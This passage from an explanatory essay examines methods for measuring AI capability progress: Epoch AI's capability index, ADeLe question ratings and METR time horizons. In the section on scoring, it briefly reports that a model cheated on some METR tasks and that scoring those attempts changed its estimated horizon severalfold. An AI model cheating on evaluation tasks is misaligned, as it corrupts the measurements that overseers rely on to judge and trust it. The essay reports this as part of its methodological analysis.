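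The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change any prediction, because the differences between them stay the same. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes doesn't change any prediction either. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the difficulty of one older benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. Because the zero point is a convention, it is meaningless to say that GPT-5, at 2.65, is 66% more capable than GPT-4, at 1.60. Fixing a different benchmark instead changed the estimates very little.

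### Where models depart from their predicted scores

Specialist models can be identified from the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores. The predictions account for an average of 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on benchmarks with at least 25.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images. This agrees with the "Claudiness" that Burnham found in his component analysis, but he used essentially the same data, so his finding doesn't corroborate theirs.

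The software fits each model's capability to that model's own scores, so a model that beats its predictions on some benchmarks has to fall short on others. The residuals are still informative because several Claude models fall short on the same benchmark, while Gemini models beat their predictions on it.

Models with nearly the same index value can score very differently on a single benchmark. In a table from late 2025, Epoch AI lists many models' index values beside their scores on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. Among the models with index values between 136.2 and 136.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning solved 22% of the problems, GPT-4.5 solved 38%, and a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 solved 51%.

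A narrow improvement can also look like a general one. Suppose a developer raises a model's coding ability by 0.6 units and changes nothing else. If the model has taken four benchmarks with similar slopes, its estimated capability rises by about 0.15 when one of them tests coding and by about 0.45 when three do. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so gains in those areas may raise their estimates more than gains elsewhere.

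Epoch AI also publishes separate index values for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. To calculate these, it keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates only the models' capabilities, using scores from one field at a time. In Epoch AI's example, a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall is better at mathematics than expected from its general level.

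These values can identify a model that is more specialised than its peers, but Epoch AI warns in *Domain-specific ECI* that they cannot show long-term trends by field. The benchmark difficulty scores come from a calculation that treats each model as having a single capability. If every developer's models improved faster in mathematics than elsewhere, that calculation would tend to underestimate the difficulty of newer mathematics benchmarks, which would hide part of the faster improvement.

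### Benchmarks that developers advertise

Ho and colleagues also checked whether models look more capable on the benchmarks that developers use to promote them. They formed two groups of benchmarks from 2024 onwards, nine on which at least one of eight developers had published a result and ten on which none had. They estimated the models' capabilities from each group, adding the same benchmark to both so that the two scales had the same zero and unit.

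Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the advertised benchmarks, slightly less than the 0.14-unit gap between o3 and GPT-5. But random divisions of the same benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size (the average p-value was 0.22), so the difference could easily be due to chance.

With only 19 benchmarks, the check could also miss a real effect of this size. Publishing a benchmark score is an imperfect sign that a developer optimised for that benchmark. A developer that trains heavily on coding problems will raise its scores on both the coding benchmarks it advertises and those it doesn't, so comparing the two groups can't detect this specialisation.

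### The trend and the current index

The capability of the best available model rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. This estimate uses data from 2023 onwards. Including the much sparser earlier data lowers it to 0.42.

To see whether a few benchmarks were responsible for the trend, Ho and colleagues repeated the calculation 100 times, each time leaving out a random selection of benchmarks. The median was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. So the trend doesn't depend on one or two benchmarks, though a bias shared by most of them would not show up in this check.

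They also asked how well a straight line drawn in September 2024 would have predicted the following year, and found that its predictions would have been slightly too low. They chose the date least favourable to the line, because the first reasoning models were about to appear and every model that set a record afterwards was a reasoning model. The estimates for older models also draw on scores published later, so a stricter test would fit the whole scale using only the scores available in September 2024.

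For the public index, Epoch AI stretched and shifted the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. These models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one unit equals about 24 points, and the trend of 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year. The table below, from Epoch AI's late-2025 data, shows how one benchmark replaces another as the index rises. A dash marks a missing score.

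| Model | Index | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 98.4 | 17% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | – | 7% | 1% |
| o1-mini (high) | 136.8 | – | 47% | 1% |
| o3 (high) | 144.3 | – | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 149.6 | – | 91% | 27% |

In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a value of 167, which is 17 points above GPT-5 after 13 months, or about 16 points a year. The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI recalculates all the values together when new results arrive and has since changed its statistical method. The method described in Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses Bayesian modelling, which gives an uncertainty for each estimate.

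The index shows improvement over a year or two more reliably than it shows which model is ahead. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. In the 2025 paper, the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly five index points, so one or two more benchmark results could reorder them.

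### A bend in April 2024

Ho and colleagues also looked for a change in the pace of progress. Their software fits two connected straight lines to the capabilities of the leading models and chooses the date where the lines meet. In the best fit, the slope changes in April 2024 from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The later slope is 1.95 times the earlier one, just under the factor of 2 they had set for declaring an acceleration. GPT-6 Astra's value fits the faster pace, since 0.689 units a year is about 16 index points a year.

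Looking for a bend in the combined scale this way often finds accelerations that aren't there. In simulations where models' capabilities rose at a constant rate with random noise, the analysis reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Each model was scored on a random quarter of the simulated benchmarks. The rate of false accelerations ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record. When the software can choose the date of the bend, a few unusually good or bad models are enough to create one.

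The probability that the April 2024 bend is false depends on how likely an acceleration seemed beforehand as well as on the 38% false-alarm rate, so it is not simply 38%. Suppose someone had thought an acceleration as likely as not, and the procedure never misses a real one. After an alarm, the probability of a real acceleration would be 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.38), or 72%. For someone who started at 20%, it would be 40%. Both figures are slightly too high, because the observed ratio fell just short of the threshold.

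Besides random noise, changes in the timing and content of benchmarks could also cause a false bend. In the simulations, new benchmarks appear at a steady rate and all measure the same capability. The paper's lists of real benchmarks, however, contain 17 released by November 2023 and 22 released from April 2024 onwards, with none in between. (The lists have one more entry than the 38 in the main analysis.) The older benchmarks consist largely of questions about language, common sense and school subjects, while the newer ones include many tests of programming, difficult mathematics and computer use.

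So the bend coincides with a change in what the benchmarks test. If developers and benchmark creators had both begun to concentrate on programming and multi-step reasoning, the measured pace would have risen even if progress elsewhere had not sped up. The bend also came about five months before the first reasoning models. This doesn't rule out a real acceleration, and Ho and colleagues point to a similar change in METR's time horizons, which the next section covers.

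### Which benchmarks count, and how much

The result also depends on how evaluators divide problems into benchmarks. Suppose a model's score on a coding benchmark implies a capability of 2.0 and its score on a mathematics benchmark implies 3.0. If the two benchmarks have similar slopes, the method would give an estimate of about 2.5. Splitting the mathematics benchmark into two equally difficult halves and entering each separately would raise the estimate to about 2.7, even though the model has answered no new questions.

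Ho and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They used averages because many benchmarks don't publish answers to individual questions, and they suggest switching to individual questions when the data are available. Splitting a benchmark would then make no difference. But MMLU, with about 16,000 questions, could outweigh a benchmark with a few hundred, so someone would still have to decide how much each should count. Users of the method can choose which benchmarks to include or how to weight them.

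The choice of new benchmarks creates a different bias. According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and unsaturated. An index of leading models needs unsaturated benchmarks, but choosing them means the collection keeps growing in areas where current models do badly.

Suppose two equally capable models each solve 60% of a large pool of problems, and their failures are unrelated. A benchmark's creators test the first model and keep only the problems it fails. The first model then scores 0% on the finished benchmark and the second scores 60%. On the joined scale, the second model looks far more capable, and if it was released later, the difference looks like progress. The bias is smaller in practice because models tend to fail on many of the same problems, few creators filter this strictly, and the other benchmarks in the table bring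 the estimates closer together. But it still favours models that the creators did not use for filtering.

The difficulty of a new benchmark is also hard to estimate while every model fails it. If GPT-5 scores 2%, the estimated difficulty is 3.3 with a slope of 6, 3.9 with a slope of 3, and 5.2 with a slope of 1.5. If leading models improve by 0.55 units a year, they would reach 50% after a little over one year with a slope of 6, but almost five years with a slope of 1.5. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The estimates should improve once some models start to succeed.

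Near-perfect scores are similarly uninformative. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives an example using a simplified version of the index. A score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier implies an index value of 161.6, with an uncertainty of 0.75. A score of 95% implies 176, with an uncertainty of 4. The leading models, which determine the trend, are therefore the hardest to place on the scale when even the difficult benchmarks become too easy for them.

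### Equal steps on the scale

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the index is linear, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. On this view, a steeper line means faster progress. But the size of a jump depends on the curve that Ho and colleagues assumed, and other curves can produce the same predictions with jumps of different sizes.

To see this, we can keep the paper's scale unchanged up to 1.7, which is close to the capability of the best models in April 2024, and shrink every distance above 1.7 to 51.1% of its length, for both models and benchmarks. GPT-5 then moves from 2.65 to 1.7 + 0.511 × 0.95 = 2.19, and the invented benchmark with D = 2.1 moves to 1.90. GPT-4 stays at 1.60.

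The prediction formula must now stretch distances above 1.7 back to their original length before applying the old curve. GPT-5 is 0.281 above the benchmark on the compressed scale, and 0.281 / 0.511 is the original 0.55, so its predicted score is still 84%. The predicted scores of all other models are also unchanged on every benchmark. But the pace after April 2024 is now 0.689 × 0.511 = 0.352 units a year, exactly the same as before that date, so the acceleration has disappeared.

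A different transformation can create an acceleration. If we replace every capability C and difficulty D with e^C and e^D, equal yearly gains on the original scale become growing gains on the new one. With C and D now standing for the new values, the formula for predicted scores becomes C^α / (C^α + D^α), which is hardly more complicated than the original.

| | Original scale | Compressed above 1.7 | Exponential |
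|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 4.95 |
| Invented benchmark's difficulty | 2.10 | 1.90 | 8.17 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 2.19 | 14.15 |
| GPT-4's predicted score | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| GPT-5's predicted score | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Pace before April 2024 | 0.352 | 0.352 | rising |
| Pace after April 2024 | 0.689 | 0.352 | rising faster |

A defender of the original scale could reply that its curves are the simplest, because every benchmark has the same S-shape, only shifted or stretched. On the compressed scale, every curve has a kink at 1.7. This is a fair argument against the compressed scale, but it is weaker against smoother alternatives, and it concerns the convenience of the formula more than the nature of capability.

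The data don't settle which curve to use either. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% in place of the S-curve, and it explained 86.8% of the variance, against 86.4% for the S-curve. With the straight line, going from 85% to 95% on a benchmark takes the same improvement in capability as going from 50% to 60%, whereas with the S-curve it takes three times as much.

The problem also affects comparisons between GPT generations. When Ho and colleagues included the older data, they estimated capabilities of 1.01 for GPT-3, 1.62 for GPT-4 and 2.61 for GPT-5. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is therefore 1.6 times as large as the step before it, although many people found it less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many models released in between made the later step less noticeable, or that the estimates for older models are unreliable. The units may also explain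 the discrepancy. With the compression applied above 1.7, the later step shrinks to 0.55, slightly less than the 0.61 from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Stretching the scale can change whether progress appears to accelerate, but it never changes which of two models is more capable or when one overtook another. It also leaves predicted benchmark scores unchanged, so a forecast such as "the best model will score 84% on this benchmark next year" has a definite meaning, unlike "progress will double." Anyone who uses the index to claim that progress has accelerated has to explain why its units are the right ones.

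### Four abilities and human baselines

A 2026 extension of the index replaces the single capability with four abilities and adds groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. People and AI models have such different strengths that a single scale can't describe both. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, highly educated people from other fields scored 22%, below chance. On VPCT, a visual test of simple physics, three volunteers scored almost 100%. Many AI models do well on GPQA Diamond and poorly on VPCT.

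In the extended version, each benchmark has four positive weights, a₁ to a₄, which determine how much each ability (θ₁ to θ₄) counts:

score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Here g is the score from random guessing, and d is the weighted sum that gives a score halfway between g and 100%. Because the formula adds the abilities, strength in one can compensate for weakness in another.

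The software finds the four abilities from the scores, and its creators named them after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

- "Fluid intelligence" covers abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI.
- "Scientific knowledge and reasoning" covers GPQA, FrontierMath and tests of specialised chemistry and biology.
- "Agentic capabilities" covers long tasks such as those in SWE-Bench Pro, where a model has to act instead of answering a question.
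- "Legacy QA" covers older question-answering benchmarks.

At the end of August 2026, the best models outperformed every human group in science, though science benchmarks reward wide recall more than research ability. On agentic tasks, the models were about level with skilled generalists. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed average adults but not experts.

A comparison with a human group depends only on order, so stretching the scale, even unevenly, doesn't change the result. The creators' forecasts depend on the scale's units because they extend straight lines. One forecast is that models will match experts on abstract puzzles by spring 2027, but the same data in different units would give a different date. Some of the human results also rest on little data, such as those from the three volunteers.

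The four-ability version predicts left-out scores much better than the one-ability version, improving the standard measure of fit by about 1,000, with a standard error of 33. Part of this improvement must come from including people in the table, because a single scale fits their results worst. The figure therefore doesn't show how badly a single scale fits AI models alone.

Estimating four abilities for each AI system instead of one should, in principle, better distinguish broad gains from narrow ones. If a new model improves only at coding, its agentic ability should rise while the others stay the same. But there are too few results to estimate four abilities well. Scores fill only 6% of the table of systems and benchmarks, and a typical system has about six.

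Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the software produced two different sets of abilities. To make the runs agree, the creators assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new model in a family such as Claude Opus is probably better than the one before it. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still worse than average adults at abstract puzzles.

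The assumption about model families is reasonable for filling gaps, but it undermines the results as evidence of general progress. Suppose a new version of a model has scores only on agentic benchmarks. Its estimated agentic ability will reflect those scores, but the estimates of its other three abilities will rise mostly because of the software's built-in assumption that they will. Strong evidence of a decline can override that assumption, but missing scores provide no such evidence. A chart of the four abilities would then show broad improvement even though only agentic ability had been measured.

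This has already happened with the older question-answering benchmarks. Nobody has run the eight that best define "legacy QA" on a model released after mid-2024, so the legacy QA values for recent models come mainly from the assumption. The creators therefore left this ability out of their forecasts, and they suggest running the old benchmarks on current models.

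## Scales of difficulty fixed without reference to the systems tested

A difficulty scale based on AI systems' own results can't reveal a weakness they all share, such as the invented game-playing systems' inability to plan. The same problem would arise with OSWorld, a real benchmark of everyday computer tasks. In 2025 the best AI systems completed a little over 40% of its tasks, so a scale based on their results would rate it as hard. Yet people complete about 72% of them, typically in under two minutes each. The tasks are short on a scale of human working time, so the low scores indicate a weakness in the systems.

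Someone could likewise have rated the invented planning games by how many moves ahead a player must think. A game that requires planning only two moves ahead would have a low rating, and a system's failure at it would reveal the weakness.

Researchers have applied two scales of this kind to language models. One is based on ratings of what each question demands, and the other on the time a skilled person needs to complete each task.

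### Rating what each question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, took 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks and ran 15 language models on them. The team includes Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, who wrote the 2018 study of game results. Their method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), rates every question on 18 dimensions:

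- Eleven are abilities, such as attention, logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and working out what other people think.
- Five are fields of knowledge: natural, social, formal and applied sciences, and everyday knowledge.
- Two are other sources of difficulty. "Atypicality" is how unlikely it is that the question has appeared elsewhere, and "volume" is how long a competent person would need, on a logarithmic scale.

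Ratings run from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above. Written rules describe each level and give three example tasks. For the academic fields of knowledge, levels 1 to 5 mostly correspond to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study. In spatial reasoning, predicting where a thrown ball will land in a mild wind is level 3, and writing assembly instructions for a complex machine is level 5. A separate figure, "unguessability", is the chance that a guess will be wrong.

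Rating this many questions by hand would have been very expensive, so GPT-4o applied the rules.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published the final version in *Nature* under the same title, with a supplement that lists some of the questions. In one, Miranda proportionally enlarges a picture 4 cm wide and 6 cm long until it is 10 cm wide, and the task is to find its new length, which is 15 cm. Both GPT-4o and a group of human raters gave the question a 2 for knowledge of formal sciences, which corresponds to middle school. None of its other 17 ratings is higher. The question has ten answer options, so its unguessability is 90%.

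GPT-4o, which was also one of the models tested, answered correctly. This counts as a success at level 2 on its curve for formal sciences. If the question has a rating of 1 for logical reasoning, it doesn't count towards the logical reasoning curve, because each curve uses only questions where no other dimension has a higher rating. Otherwise a model could fail for reasons that have little to do with the dimension the curve measures.

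A model's ability on a dimension is the level at which its curve reaches 50%. For knowledge of natural sciences, Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the collection contained 500 copies of every level-5 question, that percentage would fall below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3.

The estimate uses only one model's results, so it does not depend on which other models are tested. The ADeLe Team contrasts this with factor analysis, which misses any ability that nearly all models have or nearly all lack, because such an ability produces almost no differences in their scores.

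### Checking the machine's ratings

To test the rules, five people rated a sample of questions. Their average agreement was 0.83 on an index where 1 means identical ratings and 0 means ratings as scattered as random ones. They then settled on consensus ratings, and GPT-4o's average agreement with these was 0.86. Researchers usually consider 0.7 good enough.

This index of agreement between raters is quite lenient. Under its usual formula, two raters who always differ by exactly one level on a six-level scale score 0.83. One level can be the difference between high-school and undergraduate knowledge, so the ratings are more reliable for comparing large groups of questions than for judging a single one.

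Some disagreements were much larger. For a question about the results of fertilization, the human raters gave a 0 for knowledge of applied sciences, while GPT-4o gave a 4. The humans may have considered it purely a biology question, which belongs to the natural sciences, whereas the applied sciences include medicine.

GPT-4o was both a rater and a test subject, so it might have rated questions as easy because it could answer them. Zhou and colleagues found little overall relationship between its rating errors and its wrong answers (average correlation −0.06), although the correlations for single dimensions ranged from −0.35 to 0.38. Another rater, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with the human consensus almost as well (0.83), and its ratings were nearly as useful for predicting the models' answers.

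### Predicting answers to unfamiliar questions

If the ratings capture what makes questions difficult, they should help predict which new questions a model will get right. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest to predict success from the 18 ratings and the unguessability figure. They tested each forest on new questions from tasks used in training, then on tasks and whole benchmarks left out of training.

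The table uses the same measure of prediction as Hardy and colleagues' comparison of factor structures, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last row uses a single rating, GPT-4o's judgment of each question's difficulty on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Information used | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 figures | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
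| Six of the 19 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes the method as about 88% accurate at predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. That number appears to be the method's result of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which is not a percentage of correct predictions.

The ratings give better predictions on unfamiliar material than a language model trained to make the same predictions from the questions' text. The language model did as well as the ratings on familiar tasks, but its score fell to 0.79 on unfamiliar tasks, and it did much worse on unfamiliar benchmarks.

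However, most of the 18 dimensions add little to the predictions. Six figures do nearly as well as all 19, and on unfamiliar benchmarks the single rating of overall difficulty is only 0.05 behind. On those benchmarks, the detailed ratings don't seem to help for some reasoning models. With DeepSeek-V3 as the rater, they score 0.67 for predicting o1's answers and 0.71 for o1-mini's, the same as GPT-4o's single rating. Zhou and colleagues think the predictions are weaker mainly because the questions aren't varied enough and too few are very hard. This is plausible for o1, which answered 84% of the questions correctly.

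The choice of dimensions still matters. Ratings based on Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of educational goals, reached only 0.58 on unfamiliar benchmarks, well below the single difficulty rating. But the most useful dimensions differed between model families, and a dimension's usefulness depends on what the benchmarks contain. For example, only about 300 questions mainly test reasoning about other people's thoughts.

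### Benchmarks that measure something else

The ratings can also show whether a benchmark tests what its creators intended. The ADeLe Team checked 14 benchmarks and gave each a validity score. The scores are consistent with taking all the dimensions that a benchmark measures or is claimed to measure, and finding the percentage that meet both conditions. SciBench, a set of science problems, had the highest score, 40%, or two dimensions out of five. Nine benchmarks scored 0%, including the LSAT, an admissions test for law schools, and a benchmark called "Reasoning".

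A score of 0% doesn't necessarily mean that the intended ability is irrelevant. Zhou and colleagues also fault benchmarks whose questions all require about the same level of that ability, because such benchmarks can't show how far a model's ability extends. Their examples include TimeQA, a benchmark of questions about time.

Some other benchmarks test reasoning less than their reputations suggest. GPQA Diamond's highest demands are on scientific knowledge, and its demands on reasoning are mostly around level 3. It is a harder subset of GPQA, but Zhou and colleagues found that it demands slightly less reasoning than the full set. GPQA was not introduced mainly as a reasoning test, though others often cite it as one. A rising score on GPQA Diamond is therefore better evidence of growing knowledge than of improved reasoning.

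The arithmetic problems in GSM8K require little of either. This explains how a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs could score nearly 100% on GSM8K, but 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a competition-mathematics benchmark, and 13.3% on the hard half. The hard half requires more reasoning, with many more questions at level 4. Someone who saw only the GSM8K score could conclude that the model reasons very well, while someone who saw only the 13.3% could conclude that it hardly reasons at all.

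These findings suggest that scores on different benchmarks also rise together because benchmarks with different names often demand the same things. For example, scores on a "science" benchmark and a "reasoning" benchmark may be correlated partly because both require knowledge.

### Progress across the 18 dimensions

Among the 15 models, larger ones were stronger mainly in the knowledge dimensions. Models that reason at length before answering were stronger in logical and quantitative reasoning, identifying relevant information, and understanding other people's thoughts. Improvement therefore extended beyond mathematics, although the result for understanding other people's thoughts rests on those 300 or so questions.

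A 2026 reanalysis combined the 18 dimensions into ten groups and plotted the abilities of 21 models against their release dates. The best models' abilities rose in all ten groups, and by the end of the period the trend had passed level 5 in each. The rise was close to a straight line in every group except attention, and no group had clearly stalled.

To add a human comparison, the analysts used 183 questions from TIMSS, an international school test, for which they had the success rates of 13- and 14-year-olds. To represent a student at the top 20% mark, they imagined one who solves every question that at least 20% of students solve and fails all the others. They calculated this student's abilities from those answers in the same way as a model's. They had enough data for seven of the ten groups, and the best models overtook the student in all seven between mid-2023 and mid-2024.

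The imagined student is probably somewhat stronger than a real student at the same rank, because real students are less consistent. A real student at the top 20% mark will miss some questions that a quarter of students get right.

The analysts drew each straight line only through models that equalled or beat all earlier models in their group, so the lines could not show newer models getting worse. A steeper line also does not mean faster progress, because a step from level 3 to level 4 in attention is not measured in the same unit as that step in knowledge of law.

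The analysts acknowledge another limitation, which can make an uneven model look more balanced than it is. Suppose a model has an ability of 6 in formal sciences and 1 in natural sciences. It fails a question rated 4 for formal sciences and 3 for natural sciences because it lacks the necessary physics. Since the formal-sciences rating is higher, the failure lowers the model's measured ability in formal sciences and does not count towards natural sciences.

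The analysts list other gaps. Their data include no Claude models, and every test was text-only. No question is rated above 5, so the highest abilities are extrapolations that depend partly on how the curves were fitted. In the original study, Zhou and colleagues added an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and gave it half the total weight.

Ratings fixed in advance can reveal a shared weakness only if one of the dimensions covers it. None of the 18 dimensions covers clicking accurately on a screen, and inaccurate clicks often caused failures in OSWorld.

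### Human working time as a scale

A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, first measured time horizons on its own software and research tasks, which take people between one second and 16 hours. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates them from nine published benchmarks.

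The calculation uses the item response curve, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's time horizon, and β (beta) determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's own tasks, β averages about 0.6. With that value, a model with a one-hour horizon has a 77% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 23% chance of completing a four-hour task.

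On these tasks, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. It may have doubled every four months in 2024, an acceleration that Ho and colleagues compare with the bend in their joined scale. After changing its set of tasks, METR (2026) combined the new results with its old results for early models and again found a doubling time of about seven months (196 days).

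Hours are easier to interpret than points on an index, but a horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that a model can do any eight-hour job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours are how long a task would take someone new to the work, such as a recent hire or outside contractor. An experienced employee who knows the project may need far less time.

### Time horizons in other fields

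The 2025 comparison tested whether the trend was specific to software. It combined existing scores with whatever information was available about how long the tasks take people, and it included records of Tesla's driver-assistance system.

| Field | Sources include | Time horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, mathematics and programming | GPQA Diamond, MATH, Mock AIME, LiveCodeBench | roughly 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
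| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving | Tesla records | not comparable | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Video-MME | no meaningful estimate | none |

METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. This is evidence that the improvement was not confined to one kind of problem.

If two fields have the same doubling time, the ratio between their time horizons stays constant, so abilities in the two fields don't become more even. Suppose a model can handle 100-minute programming tasks and two-minute computer-use tasks. After three doublings in each field, the figures are 800 minutes and 16 minutes. At four months per doubling, a field with horizons 50 times shorter is almost two years behind, which matches METR's estimate for computer use.

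The choice of benchmarks probably favoured fields with fast progress. METR could use only benchmarks on which many leading systems had published scores, and it notes that people may tend to create benchmarks where they expect progress soon. The comparison covers hardly any of the skills required in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Computer use was the only field included with a very short horizon, so there was little evidence on whether such fields usually catch up.

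### Estimating a horizon from an old score

Many published results give only a percentage for a whole benchmark, which isn't enough to estimate both the horizon and β. In those cases, METR assumed that β was 0.6, as on its own tasks.

The assumption can make a large difference. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes a person 20 minutes and a model completes 90% of them. Its horizon is about 250 minutes if β = 0.6 and 71 minutes if β = 1.2. Both values fit the score equally well, because the benchmark has no tasks longer than 20 minutes, on which the model might fail more often.

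METR saw this effect when it tried the shortcut on LiveCodeBench, where it also had separate results for easy, medium and hard problems. The true β was much higher than 0.6, so the shortcut greatly overestimated the best models' horizons and made progress look faster than it was.

The human times were often rough estimates too. For LiveCodeBench, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, based on his memory of how long similar ones took him when he was preparing for job interviews. For MATH, he timed himself on 28 problems and got 24 right. For Mock AIME, he divided the exam's three hours among its 15 questions, assuming that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. GPQA Diamond had better data, with times from two experts for each question.

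An error that doubles all the human times in a benchmark also doubles every horizon but leaves the doubling time unchanged. An error that affects only the hard problems changes the doubling time too. METR therefore advises readers to treat any single benchmark's result as noisy and to rely more on the overall pattern.

### Few long tasks and the scoring of cheating

METR's measurements depend on few tasks at the lengths that matter most. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models' time horizons during 2025 were between one and four hours, a range that contained just 14 tasks. Tasks outside this range also affect the estimate, but a few unusual tasks within it could noticeably shift a model's horizon.

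Scoring rules can matter even more. METR's June 2026 estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending only on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. Counting these attempts as successes rather than failures raises the estimate. The highest figure is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, which would be over two and a half years of progress at seven months per doubling. The two larger figures are far beyond the 16-hour limit of METR's original tasks, so they depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

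### When human time does not predict machine failure

The time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems. METR found that this was true for its own tasks and for LiveCodeBench, but not for videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of the questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of those about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. If this slow decline continued, the model's time horizon would be more than 1,000 minutes of video.

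The long videos might have been easy because most of their content was irrelevant to the questions. To check this, METR ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which records how much of each video a viewer needs to see. Each doubling of the relevant length lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, and the result was compatible with no effect. METR suspects that questions about long videos don't require more steps than questions about short ones. Video length is also a poor measure of how long a person needs to answer, since people can skip through a video.

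Price was no better as a substitute for difficulty. SWE-Lancer consists of real freelance programming jobs, and o1's success on a job was not significantly related to how much it paid.

Human time can also be misleading where machines have an unusual advantage or handicap. Language models can quickly find a fact in a text that would take a person days to read. But in the OSWorld benchmark, more than 75% of the failures examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks, often after the system had planned the right steps. A short time horizon there may reflect poor mouse control more than an inability to do longer tasks.

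On GPQA Diamond, the time humans take to answer a question seemed strongly related to whether GPT-4 Turbo got it right, but only weakly related for the much better Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions that the best models still miss don't take experts particularly long to answer. METR suggests investigating whether some of these questions have the wrong answer marked as correct.

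## Retesting systems on new problems

An analyst who has only old scores can't tell whether a system solved the problems or remembered the answers. The most direct check is to test the same systems on problems they cannot have seen. Researchers make such problems in three ways, which detect different weaknesses.

Suppose a benchmark includes the problem "Tom has 3 boxes of 12 eggs, and 5 eggs break. How many whole eggs are left?" The answer is 31.

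- For a **remake**, new authors follow the original recipe and write more problems of the same sort, perhaps about packs of pens. A system that memorised the old answers will do worse on these.
- For an **altered test**, researchers keep the old problems but change some details. If 5 of Tom's eggs are brown instead of broken, 36 whole eggs are left, and a system that relies on familiar wording may still subtract 5.
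- A **new family** of problems requires a different skill, such as working out the rules of an unfamiliar game. A system that its developers drilled in arithmetic may fail here, however good its arithmetic is.

A system can therefore pass a remake and still be a specialist.

A lower score on new problems doesn't prove that a system memorised the old ones, because the new ones may be harder. Suppose an older system, finished before the benchmark was published, falls from 60% to 55% on a remade version, and a newer one falls from 90% to 75%. The older system can't have seen the answers, so its drop suggests that the new version is slightly harder. If the extra difficulty lowers both scores by about 5 points, 10 points of the newer system's drop remain unexplained.

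### Two remade tests

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and for years researchers measured progress in image recognition on the same 50,000 of them. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedure to build new test sets of 10,000 photographs each. They collected pictures from Flickr and paid online workers to say whether each one showed the object in its label.

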